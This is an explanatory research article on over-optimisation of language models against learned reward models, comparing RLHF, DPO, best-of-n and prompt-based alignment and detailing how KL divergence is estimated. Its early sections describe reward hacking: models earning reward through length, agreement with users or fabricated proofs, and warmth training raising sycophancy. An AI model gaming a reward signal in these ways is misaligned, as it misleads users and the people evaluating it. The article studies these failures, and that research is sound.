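# Over-optimisation against learned preferences: does alignment through context drift less than fine-tuning?

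## What is being optimised, and three meanings of drift

Over-optimisation is a failure in the alignment of language models. Developers adjust a model so that its responses score well on a learned measure of what people like. The responses improve at first, but past some point their quality falls while the score keeps rising. Developers usually adjust a model by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This also risks moving the model far from where it started and making it worse at unrelated tasks. Alternatively, developers can leave the weights alone and steer the model by adding instructions or examples to its context, the text that precedes its response. It is unclear whether this avoids the harms of weight training or just has smaller effects, both good and bad.

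### From a pretrained model to a policy

A language model is a conditional probability distribution over text. Given a query x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y and answers by sampling one. Alignment researchers call the model a *policy*, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the first stage, fits the distribution to a vast body of text by training the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This alone does not make the model an assistant. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a model that has only been pretrained tends to respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

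A model may well already contain the knowledge needed for a good answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe alignment as selecting desired behaviour from a very wide range of abilities. A coding assistant should be able to recognise common programming mistakes but write code that resembles the rarer, better code in its training data. Likewise, a model should have information about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers.

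*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the standard form of the recipe. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, on demonstrations of good behaviour for about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, the team trained the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

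A reward model takes a query and a response and returns one number, r. To get from choices between pairs to a number, most researchers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the two together like this:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and a reward of 2.4 means nothing by itself. A response that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win about 95%.

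The contractors in the OpenAI study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who labelled their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. That is respectable, since people differ, but the models still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), identifies problems besides noise. Nobody observes the true objective, and a single score has to stand for truthfulness, helpfulness, safety and much else. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can therefore receive the same score. Easily detected features that often accompanied approval, like length or agreement with the user, can earn reward without any gain in substance. Developers sometimes replace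 the human judges with an AI judge. Comparisons then cost less, but the target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including that model's biases.

A *preference signal* is any learned judgement of which response is better, such as one from a reward model or an AI judge. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect score that a method actually optimises, and the *gold reward* is the independent measure of quality against which researchers check it. In theoretical work such as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), the gold reward reflects user preferences perfectly. Experimenters have to use an imperfect substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans, and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts to serve as proxies.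 The paper frames the problem using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Over-optimisation* here strictly means that further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

### Routes to alignment

*PLOT* (2026) divides alignment methods into those that adjust a model's parameters and those that act only when the model generates text. The first group includes *preference optimisation*, which uses gradient steps to change the model's weights to fit a preference signal. RLHF and DPO are its best-known forms. The second group consists of *tuning-free methods*, of which best-of-n and context-based alignment are relevant here.

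**RLHF.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective sets reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[r] − λ · D(aligned‖reference)

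E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The *reference model* is the model before this stage of training, typically the SFT model, as *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. λ (β in many papers) sets the strength of the penalty on distance. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

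The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and one of them scores a point higher. At λ = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other. At λ = 0.1, it produces it about 22,000 times as often. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, the policy almost always chooses the higher-scoring response, even though the small difference in score may be only error in the reward model.

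**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation reads the same formula backwards. If the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/λ), then λ times the log-ratio of policy to reference model recovers the reward, up to a term that depends only on the query. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares two responses to one query. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs directly, by minimising

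−log σ( λ·log[aligned(y⁺)/reference(y⁺)] − λ·log[aligned(y⁻)/reference(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each step raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with more force on the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. The proxy has not gone away. It now sits inside the policy, as an implicit reward fitted to the same finite set of choices. The penalty on distance also becomes implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes: the reference model appears in the formula, but no separate term measures how far the policy has moved.

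**Best-of-n** draws n responses to a query from an unchanged model, scores them with a reward model, and gives the user the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation; Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000. The sampling and scoring must be repeated for every query, whereas training is done once. Best-of-n can still over-optimise even though the weights don't change, because it selects responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

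**Context-based alignment.** Language models can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Lin and colleagues used it to turn pretrained models into assistants. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction (a system prompt) and three fixed question-and-answer pairs before the user's query. They wrote the sample answers like those of a polished assistant. Each answer addresses the question, lists detailed points, and ends with a summary and any safety caveats.

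Lin and colleagues had a reason to expect so little text to be enough. They took responses from an aligned model, Llama-2-chat, and checked how its pretrained counterpart ranked the token at each position. Across 1,000 examples, the aligned model's token was ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However" or "cannot". This is suggestive, but it probably understates what tuning does. The pretrained model was always continuing the aligned model's own words, and a few different words at the start of a response can change the rest of it. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences early in the response.

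A context can also include scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, sampled eight outputs for the same input, listed them with their scores in ascending order, and asked the model for a better one, over ten rounds. On tasks built from reading-comprehension and mathematics benchmarks, outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74 for five open-weight models. When they shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlation dropped to about zero. This suggests that the model responds to the scores themselves, so a misleading score could presumably lead it to worse outputs. Kaneko and Baldwin compare the process to reinforcement learning, but claim an exact match only for a much simplified model.

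A prompt that contains no scores may still have been optimised against a proxy reward. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a strong prompted version of GPT-3 as a baseline, so two of them spent an hour each searching for good prefixes, and they chose the prefix whose responses got the highest reward-model score. This manual search applied very little optimisation pressure; an automated search over thousands of prompts would apply much more.

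### Three things called drift

People who say an aligned model has drifted may mean that its outputs have changed, that it has learned to produce outputs the scorer rates highly but users do not, or that it has lost abilities. These claims need separate measurements.

Distance between output distributions is the most neutral of the three meanings of drift. Researchers usually report it as KL divergence from the reference model. Some distance is unavoidable, because a method that changed no probabilities could not align the model. Tuning-free methods also produce it: responses chosen by best-of-n selection follow a different distribution from the model's raw samples, even though the weights are unchanged. The size of the distance does not show what has changed. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move in directions unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without any gain, while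 a small, well-aimed shift can alter behaviour substantially. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

Drift can mean that the proxy reward diverges from the gold reward, which changes what a given proxy score means. The gap often opens while users are still getting better responses, because the proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward. Over-optimisation begins only when the gold reward starts to fall. Telling these two stages apart requires a gold measure, because the proxy reward looks equally good in both.

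Loss of general capability is called the *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues saw it when RLHF lowered their model's results on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and their contractors liked the responses just as well. Many researchers use KL divergence as a proxy for this loss, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note. This relies on the plausible assumption that a model close to the original has kept its abilities.

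A model's output distribution can drift with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model's side of real conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on the result. The new style changes the wording of nearly every response, so the output distribution must have moved. Across test conditions, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

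The researchers rewrote the same conversations in a friendly, empathetic style and trained five models on them. Scores on two standard capability tests, MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), mostly stayed the same, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. But errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 points on average, and rose more when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. Anyone who checked only the standard tests would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. The training was supervised fine-tuning on rewritten text, with no reward model, so the result illustrates the differences between kinds of drift but is not evidence about over-optimisation.

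### The question

For the same gain in preferred behaviour, does a context produce less of each kind of drift than gradient training does?

A fair comparison of drift requires the same gain from both methods. Contractors preferred the RLHF-trained model of Ouyang and colleagues to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the winning prefix in 71%, so the prefix closed only part of the gap. If the prompted model had also kept more of its abilities, that would have been a poor argument for prompting, because the model had improved less. The same problem arises in the warmth experiments. In the preprint of that study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two of the original models a system prompt that asked for warmth. Errors rose again, by up to 12 points for one model and 14 for the other when users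 voiced a false belief, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. This favours prompting only if the prompted models had become as warm as the fine-tuned ones. A fair comparison also has to measure the gain by a gold reward, since two methods can reach the same proxy reward with responses of unequal quality.

The starting points also need to match. RLHF usually starts from an SFT model and URIAL from a pretrained one, and we can infer little about the distance from one model by measuring the distance from the other.

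Loss of capability has to be tested with the prompt in place. Removing the prompt restores the original model, so a context cannot permanently destroy an ability. But users interact with the model while the prompt is present. If the prompt makes it reason worse or refuse questions it could have answered, this affects them even though the weights are unchanged.

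## How distance from the reference model is measured

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the usual measure of how far alignment has moved a model, compares the probabilities that the aligned model and the reference model give to each response. For a query x, it is

D(aligned‖reference) = Σ aligned(y|x) · log[ aligned(y|x) / reference(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. This is the average of a log-ratio. Take a response that the aligned model produces, divide its probability under the aligned model by its probability under the reference model, and take the natural logarithm. The average over all the aligned model's responses is the divergence, in units called nats. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit.

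### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the query and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence between whole responses is also a sum:

D(aligned‖reference) = average over the aligned model's responses of (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …)

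Dₜ is the KL divergence between the aligned and reference models' distributions for token t, given the same query and preceding tokens. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between their distributions over full responses is the sum of Dₜ over all tokens, averaged over the aligned model's responses. The preceding tokens must therefore come from the aligned model.

A divergence of 0.02 nats at a single token is hard to notice. It is roughly what results when a choice between two equally likely words becomes a 60–40 choice. Over a 500-token response, it adds up to 10 nats, which makes a typical response about 22,000 times as probable under the aligned model as under the reference model.

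A response's total distance from the reference model depends on its length. If alignment makes a model write 500 tokens where it used to write 200, a constant 0.02 nats per token gives 10 nats instead of 4. Per-token and per-response figures can therefore rank two methods in opposite orders, and we can convert between them only if we know how long the responses were.

### What each direction penalises

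KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the aligned model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

D(aligned‖reference) = 0.7·log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.2) = 0.085 nats

D(reference‖aligned) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.2) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.1) = 0.092 nats

The two values are close because the shift is small. A larger shift can make them very different. If the aligned model always answers A, D(aligned‖reference) is only 0.69 nats, since A was already a common response, but D(reference‖aligned) is infinite, because the reference model sometimes produces B and C and the aligned model never does.

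Suppose instead that the aligned model gives a tenth of its probability to a fourth response, D, which the reference model produces once in a million attempts, and keeps A, B and C in the same proportions as before. D(aligned‖reference) is then 1.06 nats, and D(reference‖aligned) is 0.11 nats.

D(aligned‖reference) is large when the aligned model writes things that the reference model almost never would, and D(reference‖aligned) is large when the aligned model stops writing things that the reference model would. The penalty in RLHF uses D(aligned‖reference), so it acts strongly against bizarre text that fools a reward model but weakly against a loss of variety. The model that always answers A has lost two of its three responses, yet its distance from the reference model by this measure is only 0.69 nats. This is a reason to be careful about treating a small distance as proof that a model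 has kept its abilities.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of exactly 500 tokens. Researchers sample responses from the aligned model instead, and ask both models how probable each one is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of turning these probabilities into an estimate. Each uses the ratio r = reference(y|x) / aligned(y|x):

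k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

In the three-response example, they take these values:

| Response | Aligned probability | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.50 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average | | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.391 | 0.054 | 0.076 |

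k1 is just the log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true divergence, but individual values vary widely. Its standard deviation here is more than four times the quantity we want to know, and a small sample can easily produce a negative estimate of something that is never negative. It would take about 2,100 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value.

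k2 is never negative and varies much less. However, its average is 0.080, about 6% too low, and more samples would not correct this.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the aligned model's responses is exactly 1, so the extra term adds nothing on average. But it tends to be high when k1 is low, and the two partly cancel. The result is unbiased and never negative, and about 80 samples are enough for the same precision that k1 reaches with 2,100.

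k3 improves on k1 most when the two distributions are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was off by 25%.

Measured over whole responses, an aligned model is often several nats from its reference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that k3 can be much worse than k1 at such distances. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews to make the reference model, then trained it with DPO to write positive reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 review openings. With one continuation per opening, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of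 2.54.

The extra term is the reason. At a distance of nearly 7 nats, r is about 0.001 for a typical response, so k3 is about 1 nat lower than k1. Their averages can agree only if a few rare responses have an enormous r. In this experiment, these were mostly negative reviews, which the reference model wrote often and the fine-tuned model almost never wrote. The estimate is too low if the sample contains none of these responses, and can be far too high if it contains one. Amini and colleagues also attribute the low average to numerical instability in calculating the ratio.

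Training software usually calculates k3 for each token and adds up the results. The ratios for single tokens are normally much closer to 1 than the ratio for a whole response, so this should make extreme values less common.

### Exact divergence at each token

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. At every position in a response, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but k1 uses only the probability of the sampled token. The new estimator calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, then adds up these values along the response. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known.

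If A, B and C were single tokens, every sample would give 0.085, with no sampling error. In longer responses some error remains, because the distributions at later positions depend on the earlier tokens. The estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than k1.

On the film reviews, the new estimator gave the same 6.76 nats as k1. Its standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1, with one response per prompt, 0.05 compared with 0.07 with five, and 0.03 compared with 0.05 with ten. The first reduction is about what doubling the number of samples would achieve. The extra computation is small compared with running the models, but the method needs full next-token distributions from both models, so it can't be used with a commercial service that reveals the probabilities of only a few tokens.

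The better estimates also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two estimators for the KL penalty, k1 and the new one, and plotted each model's reward against its distance from the reference, which is the usual way to compare alignment methods. Models trained with the new estimator produced 76% of the best observed trade-offs between reward and distance. The highest expected reward attainable at each distance is called the *reward–KL frontier*, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a KL estimator that lets them locate it in theory.

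### Why an accurate estimate can be a bad penalty

An estimator can measure distance correctly and still push training in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for k1 and k3. To penalise distance, a training algorithm needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which shows how the distance would change if the weights changed slightly. Changing the weights alters both the log-ratio of any given response and which responses the model produces. Some software adds the estimator directly to the training loss, so its automatic differentiation captures only the change in the log-ratio.

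Adding k1 to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. For k3, which the popular algorithm GRPO adds to the loss, the gradient at each token is on average that of D(reference‖aligned), whereas the objective uses D(aligned‖reference). Subtracting k1 from the reward instead, as in the PPO of Ouyang and colleagues, gives the correct gradient.

Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned one, on mathematics problems. The reference for each was the same model before this training. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was often unstable with k1 in the loss, and it collapsed with k3 in the reward. Models trained with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions, which were outside the training domain.

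The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so the performance results may not carry over to learned preferences, but the mathematics does. Two studies that both report a KL penalty of λ = 0.05 may have penalised different quantities, so comparing their measured distances is safer than comparing their penalties.

### Best-of-n

We can't read the probability of a best-of-n response directly from the model. It depends on what share of the model's other possible responses would score lower. Researchers have therefore relied on a formula that requires only n:

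D(best-of-n‖reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 nats at n = 1, 1.84 at n = 16, 5.91 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest number of samples that Gao and colleagues used. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats.

The formula comes from ranking responses. Let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher than a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u over best-of-n samples is −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

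The distance doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. A reward model that ranked responses by a fixed but meaningless rule would produce the same distance as an excellent one. Two best-of-16 systems can both be 1.84 nats from the reference even if one gives users much better responses than the other.

The derivation also treats u as continuous, which assumes that each response has negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the distance. A response with noticeable probability covers a range of values of u. Selection favours the top of that range, and the formula counts this shift as distance even though every value in the range gives the same response.

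In the three-response example, the formula overstates the distance from the reference model. Suppose a reward model ranks A above B and B above C. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, which is 0.165 nats from the reference, while the formula gives 0.193. Best-of-16 returns A almost every time, so the true distance is 0.69 nats and stays there as n increases. The formula gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and keeps growing with n.

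The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. This usually holds for essays and long explanations, but it fails for questions with short, predictable answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula's value was clearly too high at about 20 samples.

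They offer a better estimate, based on the probability ε that the reference model gives to the selected response. When n·ε is small, the estimate nearly matches the formula. When n·ε is large, it levels off near log(1/ε), as the true distance does. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true distance. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

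Beirami and colleagues simplify their proof by assuming that no two responses get the same score and that the number of possible responses is finite. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that reaches similar bounds without the first assumption.

A plot comparing best-of-n with RLHF may place best-of-n further from the reference model than it really is if it uses the formula for best-of-n and a sampled estimate for RLHF. The true trade-off between reward and distance for best-of-n is at least as good as the plot shows.

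Some systems use a simpler rule and sample until a response reaches a set score. If a share w of the reference model's responses reach that score, the distance is exactly log(1/w). For one response in a hundred, this is 4.6 nats.

### Measuring a prompted model

A prompt changes the distribution of responses without changing the weights, so KL divergence applies to it as well. Let c be the added context. The aligned policy is the model with c in front of the query, and the reference is the same model without it:

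D(aligned‖reference) = average of Σ log[ model(yₜ | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / model(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

One can estimate this by sampling responses with the context in place, then running the model over each response with and without the context and recording the probability of every token. The estimate is the sum of the log-ratios within each response, averaged over responses and queries. It excludes the context's own tokens because the model doesn't generate them. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator works here too. Amini and colleagues note that interpretability researchers already use KL divergence to measure the effect of prompts. Kaneko and Baldwin derive a theoretical limit on the effect of a single step of attention, but only in a simplified model, so the effect in a real model has to be measured.

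The result depends heavily on what "without the context" means. A pretrained model often fails to answer a bare question, so any context that gets it to answer will move it a long way. Lin and colleagues gave their simplest baseline a Markdown-style template with markers showing where the instruction ends and the response begins. URIAL's distance from this baseline would reflect its instruction and examples, while its distance from the bare question would also include the effect of making the model behave like an assistant. Both measurements are valid, but only the distance from the bare question includes the context's full effect.

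Chat templates cause a similar problem. Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations with hidden markers around each turn, and pretrained models usually aren't. Changing the format can alter how a model begins its response and whether it stops in the right place. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for the opening words that best induced pretrained models to reason. The best words differed between prompt formats as well as between models.

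A single formatting token can also dominate the total. Suppose a prompted model almost always ends its response at a certain point, where the reference model would do so one time in a thousand. The end marker alone adds nearly 7 nats. This is a real difference in behaviour, since an unprompted model might carry on and write the user's next question, but it is unrelated to the content of the answer, so it helps to report such tokens separately.

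Estimating D(aligned‖reference) requires scoring random samples from the aligned policy. In the three-response example, averaging log(aligned/reference) over the aligned model's responses gives 0.085. Averaging it over the reference model's responses gives −0.092, which is D(reference‖aligned) with its sign reversed. Responses written by people or by a third model give neither divergence. Nor does the single most likely response to each query, because it leaves out everything else the model might have written. Sampling settings also matter, because a low temperature favours the most likely tokens, so a user who receives responses sampled that way sees a different distribution from the one the model's raw probabilities describe.

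Finally, the average distance depends on which queries are tested. A safety instruction may hardly affect the answer to a cooking question but completely change the response to a request for help with a crime. If the distance is 0.1 nats for 95% of queries and 20 nats for the rest, the average is about 1.1 nats, which describes neither group. The prompt would appear to do almost nothing if the test set contained only cooking questions.

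To compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one, researchers should use the same starting weights, baseline format and queries for both. Each system generates its own responses, and the original model scores both sets without the added context. If the fine-tuned model normally runs with a system prompt, that prompt is part of the aligned policy, so its effect also counts towards the measured distance.

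### Token ranks and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Many studies use measures that are easier to interpret than a total in nats. Lin and colleagues' token-rank shift makes it easy to see which words alignment has changed, and it requires only one response per query. The aligned model writes the response by choosing the most likely token at every step, and the researchers check where the reference model ranks each token. They call a position unshifted if its token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

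Ranks don't show how much probabilities change, though. Suppose the reference model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.40 and alignment raises this to 0.99. The position counts as unshifted, but its KL divergence is about 0.86 nats if the other tokens keep their relative shares. A long response made up entirely of such positions would show no shift but be hundreds of nats from the reference. Conversely, when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can swap their ranks. Lin and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the KL divergence and the reference model's probability for the chosen token at each position.

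The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position instead. It compares both next-token distributions with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ D(aligned‖M) + ½ D(reference‖M)

In the three-response example, M is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.022 nats. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, whereas KL divergence can be infinite. Zero probabilities often occur in practice because many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average.

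Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so it hardly changes when two distributions that already barely overlap move further apart. The values at each position also don't add up to the divergence between whole responses, because Jensen–Shannon divergence has no equivalent of the chain rule for KL divergence. If a study reports only these values, we can't place its models on a plot of reward against KL divergence.

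Both measures are commonly summarised as the share of positions that changed, which can be very misleading. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. On responses to a competition exam, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The team then generated solutions with the pretrained model but inserted a small fraction of tokens chosen by a trained model, which was enough to recover the gains from training. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the pretrained model's choices erased those gains.

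Wang, Dravid and colleagues found an even more concentrated change. KL divergence, measured in both directions along responses from models trained by reinforcement learning, peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. When they forced Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained model, to begin its responses with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 42% to 78%. The model already began about 14% of its responses this way, so the forced opening put it only about 2 nats from its normal behaviour, by the same log(1/w) rule that applies to sampling until a response passes. Its responses averaged 6,700 tokens, so the distance was 0.0003 nats per token.

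## Theory: what a limit on distance guarantees

In that experiment, a shift of about 2 nats nearly doubled a model's accuracy, and a shift of the same size in another direction could presumably do as much damage. RLHF penalises distance from the reference model to try to prevent such damage. The penalty gives some protection, but how much depends mainly on where the proxy reward is wrong.

### The best policy at each distance

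For a single query, the RLHF objective, E[r] − λ · D(aligned‖reference), has an exact solution, the reference model reweighted by the reward:

best(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's responses. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = λ · log[best(y)/reference(y)] + λ · log Z

Substituting this into the objective turns the value of any policy into

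λ · log Z − λ · D(policy‖best)

λ · log Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only for the best policy itself, so every other policy scores lower. This also means that no policy at the same distance from the reference model can have a higher expected reward, because it would then score higher on the objective. Varying λ therefore traces out the whole reward–KL frontier.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how much reward the best policy gains. Averaging r(y) over the best policy's responses gives λ · D(aligned‖reference) + λ · log Z. Averaging it over the reference model's responses gives −λ · D(reference‖aligned) + λ · log Z. The gain is the difference:

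gain = λ · [ D(aligned‖reference) + D(reference‖aligned) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. The two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats, and the average reward rises by their sum, 0.231.

Using this identity directly would require samples from a policy that nobody has trained yet. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference model's own responses:

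gain in s = Cov( s, exp(r/λ)/Z )

Here s can be any reward, including the gold reward when r is the proxy. About 1,000 samples per query usually gave a good estimate. Small values of λ needed more samples, because a few high-scoring responses then receive most of the weight. The researchers could use these estimates to check how close training gets to the frontier for real models.

The covariance form also helps explain when over-optimisation begins. If the penalty weakens slightly, the average gold reward changes in proportion to the covariance between gold and proxy rewards among the current policy's responses. The two rewards may agree well across the reference model's responses but disagree among those with the highest proxy rewards. In that case, as the penalty weakens, the average gold reward rises until the covariance reaches zero, then falls as the covariance becomes negative.

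### The square-root law

Researchers had previously described the gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their identity disproves this, which is too strong. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/λ) moves the whole distribution up by σ²/λ and leaves its shape alone. The divergence is σ²/(2λ²) in both directions, so the identity gives a gain of σ²/λ. Eliminating λ gives

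gain = σ · √(2 · D(aligned‖reference))

The square-root law is therefore a special case of the new identity, exact for normally distributed rewards. It is also a good approximation for many other rewards when the distance is small. For the two responses above, it predicts a gain of 0.235, close to the true 0.231. It fails at larger distances. A policy that always gives the better response is 0.69 nats from the reference model, where the law predicts a gain of 0.59, but the maximum possible gain is 0.5.

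The identity rules out the square-root law as a universal formula. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge, the law is still an upper bound whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

Under the square-root law, doubling the gain takes four times the distance. Best-of-n comes close to the limit without any training. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77σ at a distance of 1.84 nats, and the maximum possible gain at that distance is 1.92σ. These gains are in the reward that the method optimises, which in practice is a proxy.

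### What an imperfect proxy costs

Let e be the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Because exp(proxy/λ) = exp(gold/λ) · exp(e/λ), training on the proxy gives the policy that training on the gold reward would have given, reweighted by exp(e/λ). Overrating a response by one point therefore raises its probability as much as one more point of gold reward would. An error that is the same for every response cancels out.

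Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to limit the shortfall, which is the gold reward lost by training on the proxy instead of the gold reward at the same λ:

shortfall ≤ (W/λ) · SD(gold) · RMS(e)

SD is the standard deviation and RMS the root mean square, both over the reference model's responses. W caps the factor by which the reweighting can multiply any response's probability. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, W can be as large as exp(2/λ). With W at that maximum, W/λ is 7.4 at λ = 1, and the bound is useful if the errors are small. At λ = 0.1, W/λ is about 5 billion, and the bound is no longer useful because the shortfall can never exceed 2.

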